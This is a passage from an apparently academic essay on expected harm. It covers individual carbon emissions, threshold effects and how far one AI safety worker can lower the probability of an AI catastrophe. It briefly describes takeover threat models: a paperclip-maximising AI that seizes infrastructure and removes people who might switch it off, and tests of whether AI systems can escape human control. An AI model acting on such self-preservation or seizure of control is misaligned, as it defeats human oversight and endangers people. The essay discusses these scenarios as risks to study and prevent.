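The marginal effect of emissions can be much larger than the average effect, because each extra degree of warming causes more deaths than the last. In Bressler's central estimate, warming causes around 100,000 deaths a year while it stays below 2 °C, but more than four million a year at 4 °C. Suppose, to simplify, that deaths rise with the square of warming. Three degrees of warming then cause nine units of death, an average of three per degree, but a slight further rise adds deaths at a rate of six per degree. Multiplying total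 deaths by one person's share of emissions would therefore give only half the deaths her emissions add.

Broome (2024), in *Writings on Climate Change to 4 November 2024*, summarises an earlier reply to critics in which he treats harm as roughly proportional to total emissions, which would make marginal and average effects equal. If Bressler is right, this is too simple, and correcting it makes each person's emissions look more harmful. The correction also implies that one person's emissions do less harm the more others cut theirs.

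### From a lifetime to a Sunday drive

Someone who emits 16 tonnes a year for 80 years emits 1,280 tonnes. Multiplying that by Bressler's two figures gives 0.29 deaths on the hotter path and 0.14 on the cooler one. The University of Michigan Center for Sustainable Systems' *Carbon Footprint* (2026) puts average emissions per person in 2023 at 17.3 tonnes in the United States and 6.6 tonnes worldwide. In Avram Hiller's example of a single drive, a Sunday driver goes 40 kilometres and emits 14.1 kilograms.

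| Emissions | Expected deaths by 2100, 4.1 °C path | Expected deaths by 2100, 2.4 °C path |
|---|---|---|
| One 40 km drive | 0.0000032 | 0.0000015 |
| One year at the American average | 0.0039 | 0.0019 |
| 80 years at 16 tonnes | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| 80 years at the world average | 0.12 | 0.06 |

Columbia University's State of the Planet points out that the figure of 0.29 deaths describes what would happen if someone released an American's lifetime emissions all at once in 2020. The lifetime figures are therefore not forecasts for any living person, whose emissions are spread over decades. Bressler counts deaths only until 2100, so a tonne emitted in 2080 would have only twenty years to cause any.

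Estimates of the harm done by the drive vary widely. Hiller started from a figure of one life per 1,840 tonnes and calculated that the drive takes 5.37 hours from someone's life, which he compared to ruining a person's afternoon. On Bressler's hotter path, the expected loss is about 17 minutes if each victim loses ten years. At Broome's four hours per tonne, it is less than three and a half minutes. Broome also cites an estimate of $185 for all the damage done by a tonne, which comes to $2.61 for the drive.

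These differences matter for the expected-value view. If the drive shortens strangers' lives by a total of five hours, an hour's fun hardly justifies it. If it shortens them by three and a half minutes and does a little other damage, Nefsky could be right that the expected harm is too small to outweigh even Ms. Lavish's pleasure.

### Why the estimates could be wrong

The future path of emissions alone changes Bressler's estimate by a factor of two. Warming under current policies will probably fall between his two scenarios, so his baseline is better read as a bad case than as a prediction.

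Uncertainty about death rates matters even more. On Bressler's low estimate for the hotter path, 1,280 tonnes would save 0.22 lives, presumably because milder winters would prevent many deaths from cold. On his high estimate, the same emissions would cause 0.87 deaths. Better records of deaths in hot, poor countries would narrow this range, and could persuade a sceptic if they ruled out its lower end.

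Bressler counts only deaths from temperature. He leaves out infectious disease, war, food shortages and floods, so he thinks his figure is probably too low. Most of the deaths in Cullity's total are from malnutrition and disease. Their estimates of 0.29 and a quarter therefore do not confirm each other, because they count largely different deaths, over periods of 80 and 1,000 years.

Adaptation could reduce the long-run toll, even though about a fifth of the carbon dioxide people emit stays in the air for centuries or longer. Broome argues that people already live in a wide range of climates and that deaths come from departures from the temperatures they are used to, so later generations will adapt if warming eventually stops. This is plausible for heat, but less so for a coastline that keeps moving inland. Bressler's formula already allows for some adaptation, but not for all of its costs.

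All these figures are for a tonne that adds to the gas in the air, but cutting a tonne can prevent less harm than this if other people then emit more. When a driver buys less petrol, other people buy a little more, as they do with chicken. If other people's extra emissions offset 40 per cent of a person's cuts (an invented figure), a lifetime without emissions would prevent 0.17 deaths instead of 0.29. Where a government caps emissions and companies trade a fixed number of permits, using less electricity may only free a permit for someone else.

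### An error about expectation?

A sceptic can accept every number above as a description of what people do together and still deny that his own drive does harm. Broome (2019), in *Against Denialism*, calls this position individual denialism. Bakshi (2023), in *Against Broome’s “Against Denialism”*, summarises Broome's argument before attacking it. Broome accepts that nobody can know what a particular drive will do. Because the atmosphere is chaotic, the drive will make typhoons form at different times and places and expose different people to cholera, which will change who dies and who survives. He grants that the drive is about as likely to do good as harm. But greenhouse gas warms the planet, and a warmer planet is more dangerous on average, so the possible harms slightly outweigh the possible benefits. The difference is the drive's expected harm, which Broome takes from economists' estimates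 of the damage per tonne.

This answers Sinnott-Armstrong's point that a drive might as easily prevent a storm as cause one. In *How would we know if we made a climate difference?*, Mintz-Woo (2019) asks sceptics on what grounds they can claim that individuals do not cause climate harm.

Bakshi objects that the argument would also condemn breathing. A person exhales about a kilogram of carbon dioxide a day, and could skip a breath now and then without noticing. The usual reply is that plants recently took this carbon out of the air, so breathing adds almost none overall. Bakshi says Broome cannot use this reply because Broome cares only about expected harm. But a gas's expected harm depends on whether it adds to warming. Bakshi also points out that staying at home changes the weather too, but staying at home adds no exhaust, so it gives no similar reason to expect more harm than good.

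Bakshi's better objection is to how the damage figures are calculated. One influential model adds a billion tonnes of carbon, works out the extra damage, and divides by a billion. He argues that using the result for a single drive begs the question, since the sceptic never denied that a billion tonnes do harm. He also accuses Broome of treating responsibility as a fixed quantity to share out.

Broome can make his argument without any claim about responsibility. If we add the billion tonnes one at a time, the changes in expected damage must sum to the total expected damage, so they can't all be zero, and the average change is a billionth of the total. A sceptic who thinks his own tonne has no expected effect must explain how it differs from the others. Isaacs and colleagues applied the same reasoning to a million chicken purchases. It is harder to reject here because no one keeps emissions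 safely below a known threshold.

Climate scientists could test part of this by running a model thousands of times with extra emissions of different sizes. No one could run enough simulations to detect the effect of one car, but the trend across larger amounts would be informative. If the average damage per tonne stayed the same as the extra emissions shrank from a billion tonnes to a million, that would support Broome, while a fall towards zero would give sceptics their first real evidence.

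### Risks spread over billions of people

The sceptic could accept that his lifetime emissions cause 0.29 deaths in expectation, but object that this raises each of eight billion people's chance of dying by only about 1 in 28 billion. It is hard to imagine anyone complaining about so small a risk. Kawall makes a related objection to Nolt, arguing that being responsible for one two-billionth of the suffering or death of two billion people is less bad than being responsible for the suffering or death of one person.

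Whether it matters that the harm is spread across many people depends on whether they share the loss itself or only the risk of it. If a tonne of emissions shortened every life equally, the four hours lost would come to less than two millionths of a second per person, and nobody would have much to complain about, but each death falls entirely on one person. Someone who poisons a bottle of water and sends it to a random address anywhere on Earth also adds only a minute risk to each life, and a stranger still dies. Spreading the risk hides who the victim is but does not make the death any less bad. Kawall may still be right about responsibility, since the poisoner acts alone and the emitter does not. His argument would also be stronger if most climate damage consisted of tiny losses shared by nearly everyone, such as slightly higher food prices.

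An act may not be wrong even if it can be expected to do some harm. Cullity (2015), in *Acts, Omissions, Emissions*, notes that noisy surroundings make some people more aggressive, so anyone who adds to the noise has some small chance of setting off a fight. Yet it is hard to believe that we all act wrongly by not being quieter. He thinks the case against emissions is stronger because the expected harm is greater, offsetting a year's emissions of 25 tonnes cost only about $550, and the harm doesn't come about through someone else's violence. But he doesn't know how to weigh these factors against one another, and leaves open whether they are enough to make emitting wrong.

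Broome thinks they are, because he regards the harm as an injustice and not merely a bad result. The rich emit knowingly and mostly for their own benefit, don't compensate the victims, and suffer little in return. (Drivers in a traffic jam, by contrast, all delay one another.) He concludes that each of us must reduce our emissions to zero, if necessary by paying for offsets that remove or prevent as much gas as we emit.

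This argument fits badly with his account of the weather. Broome says we owe justice to particular people, and he accepts that if a whole generation cut its emissions, different people would meet and have children at different times. Within a couple of generations, the world would contain entirely different people, so no one alive then could complain that the earlier generation's emissions had made them worse off. He thinks one person's emissions avoid this problem because they change the identities of only a few people. But if a single Sunday drive makes the world's weather entirely different within decades, it will surely change when a great many couples conceive, and many of the people it later harms would not have existed without it.

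Offsetting raises a similar difficulty, as Bakshi notes. Removing a tonne elsewhere can return the expected number of deaths to its previous level, but it does not undo the drive's effects on the weather, so different people may still die. If the driver owes justice to each of them, it is unclear whether the offset fulfils that duty. These difficulties do not affect the claim that the drive does expected harm, because that claim depends on how many people die or lose years of life, not on who they are.

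## Gradual harm and threshold harm in climate change and AI catastrophe

Broome can estimate the harm of one tonne of carbon dioxide from the harm of a billion tonnes because the damage grows with the total. Street noise likewise grows with each passing car. Other harms occur only once a threshold is crossed, as when rising water bursts a dam. The effect of one more act therefore depends on the harm function, which gives the amount of harm at each level of the underlying quantity, such as total emissions.

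### Slopes and steps

If harm is a smooth function of the total, one more unit does harm equal to the slope at the current total. The slope can be greater than the average harm per unit, as it is for climate deaths in Bressler's model, or smaller if the curve flattens out. For example, one more bag of rubbish spoils a clean lane but hardly changes a tip. As long as the curve keeps rising, each unit does some harm, so it is false that the harm would be the same without my act.

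A harm with a single threshold is a step instead of a slope. When nobody knows where the threshold is, the chance that one more unit crosses it is the threshold's probability density at the total that everyone else reaches. This is the probability that the threshold lies within the next unit:

expected harm of one unit = probability density at that total × harm of crossing the threshold

Suppose several factories pour waste into a town's only lake. If the total passes some threshold, the water will become permanently undrinkable, which would cost the town $100 million. Engineers' best estimate of the threshold is 1,000,000 barrels, and their uncertainty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50,000 barrels.

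| Barrels from everyone else | Chance that one more crosses the threshold | Expected harm of one more | Chance if the water is still safe at this total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 850,000 | 0.09 in a million | $9 | 0.09 in a million |
| 1,000,000 | 8 in a million | $800 | 16 in a million |
| 1,150,000 | 0.09 in a million | $9 | 66 in a million |

The chance in the second column is about 90 times smaller at three standard deviations from the mean than at the mean. If the threshold is where the engineers expect, the average effect is $100 a barrel, but one more barrel may do eight times that much expected harm or less than a tenth as much. The butcher's customer could rely on the average because a threshold recurs every 25 chickens and the next one is never far away, but the lake has only one threshold.

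Hedden points out that as people learn more about where the thresholds are and what others will do, the expected effect of their own act usually falls, unless they turn out to be right at a threshold. If the engineers knew so little that the standard deviation was 500,000, one more barrel would cause about $80 of expected harm at any of these totals. Better evidence raises this to $800 in the middle row and lowers it to $9 in the other two.

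The last column shows why a good record can mislead. The engineers were almost sure that the threshold would come by 1,150,000 barrels. If the water is still safe at that point, their estimate implies that the next barrel is more dangerous than any before it. In practice they would also begin to suspect that they had estimated the threshold too low, which would reduce the risk they assign to the next barrel.

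All of this depends on the total that people eventually reach. If the other factories will pour in two million barrels whatever one owner does, his barrel at most brings the loss forward slightly. He then needs another reason to stop, such as complicity, or he may do more good by pressing for a ban. His reason based on expected value is strongest when the final total will be close to the best estimate of the threshold. The outcome is also most uncertain then, so his reason on the helping view is strongest too.

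### Climate change has both

Warming rises roughly in proportion to total carbon dioxide emissions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, estimated in 2021 that every trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about 0.45 °C. Each addition to the air traps slightly less heat than the one before, but the oceans and forests also absorb a smaller share of emissions as the total grows, and the two effects roughly cancel out. Deaths rise faster than temperature, so each further degree of warming does more damage than the last.

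Tipping points add steps to this curve. A tipping point is a level of warming beyond which part of the climate system, such as an ice sheet, keeps changing by itself and is hard to restore. The *Global Tipping Points Report 2025*, by scientists led from the University of Exeter, put the tipping point for warm-water coral reefs at about 1.2 °C of warming, which the world has already passed. One more tonne of emissions is therefore unlikely to determine whether reefs cross it, though it may still affect how many survive.

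Other tipping points probably lie ahead. Suppose, using invented figures, that an ice sheet will collapse at some level of warming between 1.5 and 3.5 °C, with every level in that range equally likely, and that the rising sea will eventually kill 100 million people. A lifetime's emissions of 1,280 tonnes warm the planet by about 0.6 billionths of a degree. If warming peaks within that range, those emissions have about a 0.3 in a billion chance of causing the collapse. The expected harm is about 0.03 deaths, a fifth of the 0.14 deaths from heat and cold on Bressler's cooler path. With several tipping points at different and uncertain temperatures, these small chances add up, and the expected harm again rises roughly steadily with emissions.

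### One overwhelming event or many disruptions

An AI catastrophe could happen abruptly or build up gradually. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls these the decisive and accumulative hypotheses. On the decisive hypothesis, a single abrupt, large-scale event causes the catastrophe. The standard example is a machine far more capable than any human, whose makers tell it to produce as many paperclips as possible. It takes over factories, power stations and computers to make more of them, and gets rid of people because they might switch it off. On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken the systems society depends on, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

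Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040. Fake images and stories have destroyed trust in the news, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and constant surveillance discourages dissent. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and regional conflicts grow into wars. A society without the earlier damage might have recovered from the same blackouts.

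Kasirzadeh likens this process to the build-up of greenhouse gases, in which each emission seems minor. The comparison is only partly right, because a society's resilience consists of many different things, such as secure power grids and trustworthy courts, rather than a single stock, and people can rebuild these much faster than they can remove carbon from the air. Her own diagram of the accumulative path includes temporary recoveries.

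Ordinary people also have different roles under the two hypotheses. Kasirzadeh quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's contrast between nuclear weapons, which a handful of powerful actors control, and climate change, which results from everyone's choices. A decisive catastrophe would be more like nuclear war, because it would depend mainly on the few organisations able to build an AI that could cause it. Many more people can help prevent an accumulative catastrophe, and much of that work does good anyway. Someone who stops AI-assisted fraud helps its victims even if society was nowhere near collapse. If the only danger is one decisive event, safety work that fails to prevent it may have achieved very little.

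One objection to the accumulative hypothesis is that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity has recovered. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites the spread of COVID-19. The pandemic shows how fast a crisis can spread, but it doesn't show that the damage would be permanent.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, argue more modestly that present AI can be a risk factor, meaning it makes a catastrophe from some other source more likely. For example, competition over AI could increase the chance of a war between great powers. A nuclear war either happens or doesn't, but its probability can rise by degrees, so anything that adds to the rivalry does some expected harm.

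### Losing influence by degrees

An AI catastrophe may not need a triggering event. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that humans could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. People have some influence because they vote and choose what to buy, but Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that economies and governments need people's work. A government that relies on taxes from its citizens has reason to educate them, and even a dictator needs soldiers who will obey him. If AI systems do most of the work and the policing, governments will need their citizens less. States funded by oil revenue already depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them.

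Each company that replaces its staff with AI would contribute slightly to this loss of influence. But Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that hold back to lose out to competitors that don't, so if a manager keeps her staff, her orders may just go to an automated rival. Venkatesh finds the same pre-emption in the clothing trade. Government action can also shift the problem instead of solving it. If the state supports everyone whom AI has put out of work, they have an income but depend on a state that no longer needs them.

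Having less say over one's society is bad at every stage, so part of this harm is gradual. It becomes an AI catastrophe only when it is permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if surviving humans have lost their influence and will never have a realistic way to restore it. The threshold is therefore a point of no return, which need not be the point at which influence runs out. People under a dictatorship may have almost no influence and still overthrow it later. The point of no return might also come earlier, while people still have a good deal of influence but no way to stop losing it.

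Kulveit and colleagues name identifying such tipping points as one of the research tasks that remain. These points may be hard to notice in time. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control over military systems could decline so subtly that nobody detects it until people have already given up their authority.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts include feedback that makes things worse but none that slows the process. People who lose their jobs may organise, and voters may demand limits on AI. If a disruption provokes enough resistance, it could even make a catastrophe less likely, so we can't assume that each disruption brings one closer. Jedlička overstates the omission, because Kulveit and colleagues do discuss protest and regulation. They argue that states could use AI to suppress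 unrest and that companies could use their wealth to influence policy. Still, they show only that resistance could fail.

### A record of chickens but not of catastrophes

Isaacs and colleagues could estimate the effect of one chicken purchase from the effect of a million because shops keep reordering and farmers have responded to changes in demand many times. An AI catastrophe can happen at most once, so nobody can calculate an average from past cases, and any survivors would learn the result too late to prevent it. A few safe years are also weak evidence that the risk is low, because a threshold harm may not appear until the last contribution, just as the lake was safe until the last barrel was added.

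Climate change has already done some damage that scientists can measure, but no modern society has lived through the collapse of an ice sheet. For an AI catastrophe, even the total harm is a guess, so any estimate of one worker's effect on it has to start from someone's judgement.

### Sums, weakest links and best shots

Efforts to prevent harm can also combine in different ways, and the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three of them in *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983). Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates them with a city's defences. If the defence depends on the strength of a single wall that every builder reinforces, their efforts add up. If attackers will climb over the lowest part of the wall, the defence depends on the weakest link. If there are several walls and only the highest one counts, it depends on the best shot.

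Suppose five AI companies have safety scores of 3, 6, 7, 7 and 8, and one more engineer can add one point to the score of whichever company she joins.

| How efforts combine | Overall safety now | What the engineer adds |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 31 | 1 point at any company |
| Weakest link | 3 | 1 point at the company with 3, nothing elsewhere |
| Best shot | 8 | 1 point at the company with 8, nothing elsewhere |

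The weakest link matters most if any one company could cause a catastrophe by itself. The engineer should then go to the most careless company, although that company may also be the least likely to listen to her. Varian shows that adding people or organisations tends to make such a system less reliable. If each company has an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one will is 4.9 per cent with five companies and 18.2 per cent with twenty. Founding another company that is just as careful as the others therefore raises the risk, unless it changes how the others behave.

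A careless company can hardly use the inefficacy argument here, because its carelessness could undo everyone else's precautions. Hirshleifer similarly argues that people act unselfishly in disasters because, when a community's survival may depend on each person doing his duty, nobody can leave it to the others. He finds that the shortfall in voluntary effort is smaller in weakest-link cases than when efforts add up, and larger in best-shot cases.

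Research can be a best-shot case. If one method would make any AI system safe and everyone could copy it, no other method would be needed. Suppose each research team has an independent 2 per cent chance of finding it. A new team adds 2 percentage points to the chance of success if it is the first, about 0.7 if there are already fifty, and less than 0.04 if there are two hundred. Real teams often share ideas and fail together, so a new team with an unusual approach may add much more than another team pursuing a popular one.

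AI safety probably combines these shapes, because developers also have to use the best method once somebody finds it. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives for developers to adopt good practices. This suggests that one more campaigner for enforceable standards may now do more good than one more researcher. That could change if more powerful systems need methods that nobody has found yet.

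The shape of the harm also affects the temptation to leave the work to others. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) explains that each company or country benefits when others invest in safety but would rather not pay for it. Leaving the work to others is most tempting when one good solution protects everyone. It makes less sense for the weakest link, because extra care by the others can't make up for what it fails to do.

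The benefits of work against a gradual loss of control are more additive. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces this loss to many AI systems acting across society, not to one defining event. It recommends that much of the response take place after AI is in use, including support for people who lose their jobs. Protecting one hospital from cyberattacks or retraining one group of workers does some good even if nobody does the same elsewhere.

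### Evidence that would tell the shapes apart

Kasirzadeh wants researchers to look for early-warning signals that a system is approaching a threshold. In ecology, one such signal is slower recovery from small shocks. If power grids and financial markets took longer to return to normal after each AI-related failure, that would support the accumulative hypothesis. If the damage grew only in proportion to the number of failures, gradual harm without a threshold would fit better. Neither result would be much evidence for or against the decisive hypothesis, on which everything could look normal until the catastrophe. To assess that risk, developers could test whether successive AI systems can escape human control. If the success rate rose slowly, they would have some idea of how close systems were to escaping reliably. If it jumped from almost zero to almost 100%, the next such jump could come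 without warning.

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the loss of human influence by measuring AI's share of the economy, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of legislation. These measures would show how much influence people had lost, but not whether they could regain it. Researchers could also record how often companies and public agencies take back decisions they have handed over to AI, and whether doing so gets harder over time. Oil states offer a rough comparison. If citizens' rights weaken steadily as the state relies more on oil, that suggests gradual harm, whereas a sudden collapse at some level of reliance would suggest a threshold.

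Some evidence already comes from ordinary users. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of conversations with AI assistants, describes people who appear to follow AI-written scripts word for word in personal decisions. In data from user feedback, conversations that could disempower people in this way became more common over time. The reason for the increase is uncertain. Also, someone who lets an assistant write her messages to her boyfriend may have as much political influence as before.

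Accident investigations could show how safety efforts combine. If most accidents happen at companies that neglected a well-known precaution, the weakest link matters most. If the most careful companies have the same accidents, the world needs a better method, and one good team might supply it. If accidents become rarer as total safety spending rises, whichever company spends the money, efforts add up and one more contributor is useful almost anywhere.

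## How far can one person change the probability of an AI catastrophe?

On the expected-value view, an engineer who is thinking of leaving her job for AI safety research has two things to estimate:

expected benefit of her career = fall in the probability of an AI catastrophe because of her work × what is at stake

The same formula applies to a donation or a campaign. For the second factor, suppose for simplicity that a catastrophe would kill all 8.2 billion people now alive, and leave out future generations. Lowering its probability by one in a million would then save 8,200 lives in expectation. Counting future generations would make this figure enormously larger, and a catastrophe that took away people's influence but not their lives would need a different measure. The first factor, the change in probability, is much harder to estimate.

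### Why her share of the total is the wrong number

A simple but questionable way to estimate one person's effect is to divide the field's total effect by the number of people in it. Suppose that 2,000 people work on AI safety and have together lowered the probability of catastrophe by 11 percentage points. Each person's share would be 55 in a million, or about 450,000 lives in expectation.

Parfit's fifth-rescuer case shows what is wrong with crediting each person with an equal share of what a group achieves. In Kagan's version, five people together save 25 lives when four would have been enough, so the fifth person's share is five lives although she added nothing. Kagan concludes that such shares have no place in consequentialist thinking.

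His shopper had no idea how close her butcher was to the next order, so she could still expect to add one chicken, which equals her share. The engineer, by contrast, knows that she would be joining an existing field. If earlier recruits chose sensibly, they took the most promising projects first, so she would probably add less than the average recruit. She could add more if she has a skill whose shortage is holding other people up. AI safety organisations report trouble finding experienced research managers and heads of operations, and one good manager may allow several researchers to start work.

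### A marginal estimate

Suppose that when the field grew from 1,000 to 2,000 people, the probability of catastrophe fell by one percentage point. Suppose also that returns are logarithmic, which means that each further doubling lowers the probability by the same amount, although it takes twice as many new people as the last. The effect of the next person is then

fall in probability ≈ 0.01 / (2,000 × ln 2) ≈ 0.0000072

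where ln 2, the natural logarithm of 2, is about 0.69. This is about 7 in a million, or 59,000 expected lives.

The average newcomer in the second thousand lowered the probability by 10 in a million. The effect fell from 14 in a million for the first of that thousand to 7 for the last, so the next person does less than that average. If the same curve goes all the way back to the first worker, the field has lowered the probability by 11 percentage points in total, and the next person's effect is between a seventh and an eighth of the average worker's since the field began.

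None of these inputs is a measurement, so it is worth changing them one at a time.

| Assumption changed | Fall in probability from the next person | Expected lives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2 in a million | 59,000 |
| The field already has 10,000 people | 1.4 in a million | 12,000 |
| Each newcomer adds as much as the last | 10 in a million | 82,000 |
| Each doubling achieves half as much as the one before | 5 in a million | 41,000 |
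| A doubling achieves 0.1 points | 0.7 in a million | 5,900 |
| A doubling achieves 0.001 points | 7 in a billion | 59 |
| A doubling raises the probability by 0.1 points | −0.7 in a million | −5,900 |

The effect of a doubling matters most by far, but nobody has measured it. Reasonable people could disagree about its size by a factor of a thousand, or about whether it is a benefit at all. The size of the field matters less, and people can at least try to count it. The shape of the curve matters little once we fix the effect of the last doubling.

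The calculation also assumes that the engineer adds a person to the field. Her effect is smaller if she takes a post that someone equally good would have filled. It is also smaller if she leaves after three years, since the people who made up the last doubling presumably stayed longer on average.

A campaigner has to estimate separately two quantities that the engineer's formula combines. Suppose she has one chance in 1,000 of deciding whether a law passes, and the law would lower the probability of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Her campaign then lowers that probability by one in a million. Political scientists could help her estimate the first figure, but not much with the second.

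### How many people and how much money?

In January 2023, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours estimated that about 400 people were working directly on reducing the chance of an AI catastrophe, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 200 to 1,000 (*New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people*). About three quarters of them did technical research, and perhaps another 800 people worked in supporting roles.

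A September 2025 count found about 1,100 people working full-time on AI safety, 600 on technical research and 500 on policy, advocacy and other work. Its compiler searched the web for AI safety organisations and estimated the staff of each. This method misses safety researchers in ordinary university departments and includes some people who work on other things, since a large institute may study AI ethics in general. The count listed 10 people at one Californian centre, but a researcher there put the true figure at about 18. But six months later, Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which suggests a few hundred.

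The assumed 2,000 is therefore a round number for a growing field that people have probably undercounted. If doubling the field has the same effect whatever its current size, the estimate for the next person doubles if the true number is 1,000 and halves if it is 4,000.

Funding for AI safety has grown faster than the number of people working on it. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists what thirteen funders gave in 2025 and expect to give in 2026. The figures add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, with more than half of the 2026 total coming from Coefficient Giving. Both totals are rough. Some money is counted twice because funders give to one another, two funders have no figure for 2025, and Coefficient's billion is for catastrophic risks in general. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is Manifund's guess, and the foundation has not published a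 list of its grants. The totals also leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

A donor can use the same formula as the engineer. Suppose doubling the $1.85 billion would lower the probability by 0.1 percentage points. A $10,000 gift would then lower it by about 8 in a billion, saving about 64 lives in expectation. In 2025, when the total was less than a third as large, the same gift would have lowered the probability more than three times as much.

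At $5,000 a life, a common rough figure for the best malaria charities, $10,000 saves two people. The two gifts would be equally good if doubling the money for AI safety lowered the probability of catastrophe by only 0.003 percentage points. To think the AI safety gift is better, the donor would have to believe the reduction would be larger than that. This does not settle which gift is better, because she may have no good reason to believe in even a 0.003-point reduction, and she may doubt that such small chances should guide her at all.

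### An early attempt at a figure per person

In 2023, a contributor to an online effective altruism forum published three models of what one more AI safety worker achieves, and called them extremely naive. The contributor measured the results in "microdooms", each a one-in-a-million probability of existential catastrophe.

The first model assumes logarithmic returns, with 350 people already in the field and a field of 100,000 lowering the probability by 20 points compared with no field. One more person then averts 49 microdooms. With 2,000 people in the field, the same formula gives about 9. This is close to the 7 calculated above, but only because the assumptions are similar, since doubling the field in this model lowers the probability by 1.2 points. The second model is linear. It assumes that growth from 350 people to 10,000 lowers the probability by 10 points, so each added person averts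 about 10 microdooms.

The remaining model assumes that the 350 had already lowered the probability by 10 points, and that a tenth of them accounted for nine tenths of that reduction. The mean is 286 microdooms, which is 10 points divided by 350. This repeats the mistake about shares, because an average does not measure how much higher the probability would have been without any one of them. The model is still useful for estimating how much individual contributions vary. The median person averts only 31 microdooms, about a ninth of the mean. If newcomers differ as much, a typical one lowers the probability by less than 1 in a million rather than 7 in a million, and most of the expected benefit comes from a few exceptional people whom nobody can reliably identify in advance.

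The contributor correctly concluded that every model gives at least one microdoom per person. But each model assumes that the field lowers the probability of a catastrophe by many percentage points, so the models' agreement is not evidence that it does.

### Thousands of specialists and billions of emitters

On Bressler's figures, an American's lifetime emissions cause between 0.14 and 0.29 expected deaths. The estimate of 59,000 lives saved by one AI safety worker is at least 200,000 times as large. Much of the gap arises because billions of people emit greenhouse gases, so each person's share of the harm is small even if the total is terrible, while only a few thousand people work on AI safety. The worker would still do as much good as the emitter does harm if doubling the field lowered the probability of catastrophe by only 0.000005 percentage points.

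This is a good reply to someone who thinks that one person must be as insignificant in AI safety as in climate change, but it does not show that the worker is significant. Bressler's estimate rests on studies of how heat and cold have affected death rates, while the estimate for AI rests on an assumption about what a thousand researchers achieved. A field may be small because few people have noticed an important problem, or because there is little anyone can usefully do.

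The advantage is also limited to people who join the small pool. Someone who uses a chatbot at work is one of a vast number of customers, so her effect on the probability of catastrophe is probably much closer to a driver's effect on the climate.

### Could the work make a catastrophe more likely?

Every positive figure so far assumes that safety work makes people safer on balance, but it could make them less safe. Suppose a new method makes each powerful AI system 10 per cent less likely to cause a catastrophe, but customers and regulators then trust the systems more, and companies release 30 per cent more of them. If the total risk is the risk per system multiplied by the number of systems, it rises by 17 per cent. A method for making systems follow instructions can also make them more useful, which brings in money to build more powerful ones sooner.

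A speaker quoted in *expected ethical value of a career in ai safety* repeats another person's claim that drawing attention to AI risk contributed to the creation of DeepMind and OpenAI and sped up AI progress. The speaker doesn't vouch for the claim, but thinks that people who want to do good have not adequately confronted it.

Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, argues that serious attempts to prevent such catastrophes are generally prone to backfire. He starts from Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cluelessness. If you help an old woman across the road, you delay some drivers and so change which children are conceived, with unknowable results. This is simple cluelessness, and you can ignore those results because you have no reason to expect them to be better or worse than if you had walked on. In complex cluelessness, you have real reasons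 to expect both good and bad effects, and it is unclear how to weigh them.

Handing out bed nets could also do harm, by breeding mosquitoes that resist insecticide or drawing skilled workers away from more urgent jobs. These side effects would recur wherever a charity works, so researchers can look for them. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, did so and judged that they were unlikely to outweigh the benefits. Nobody can check a record of prevented catastrophes in the same way. Friederich gives examples of how attempts at prevention might backfire. Cutting nuclear stockpiles could make a first strike more attractive by weakening the other side's ability to retaliate. Research on enhanced pathogens, meant to guard against pandemics, could start one. A careful company that tries to stay ahead of careless rivals could bring about dangerous AI before anyone knows how to control it.

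Such examples show that the sign of the effect is uncertain, but not that the good and bad effects cancel out. If the engineer thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that doubling the field lowers the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point and a 40 per cent chance that it raises it by the same amount, the expected fall is 0.2 points. Her career then saves 12,000 expected lives instead of 59,000. If she puts the chance of a good effect at 50 per cent, the expected benefit is zero, and below that she should stay out of the field. Friederich's argument mainly challenges the 60 per cent estimate, because the engineer has so little evidence for choosing it over 45 per cent.

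A person who works on AI safety is also not the best judge of how much her work changes the probability of a catastrophe. In the forum discussion *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks*, a contributor admits that people who have spent a lot of time on AI safety, the contributor included, probably have a motivated bias about what their work does.

Friederich's AI example concerns a company that builds powerful systems in order to make them safe. The risk of speeding up AI development is much smaller for someone who tests other people's systems for dangerous behaviour or campaigns for inspections. This work can also backfire, for instance if a system passes a poor test and everyone becomes less careful. But the engineer doesn't have to assume that all safety work is equally likely to backfire, and can choose work whose likely side effects are mild.

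### The climber and the chalk

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, go further and argue that safety work may do harm precisely by succeeding. They describe a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. With the chalk she will climb higher, so when she falls she may die instead of breaking a few bones, and it would be wrong to give it to her. The argument about AI has four premises:

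1. A safety failure will happen. (They suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to go.
3. Safety work raises the level of power we should expect AI to have reached when it first fails.
4. We should not do what we expect to make things worse.

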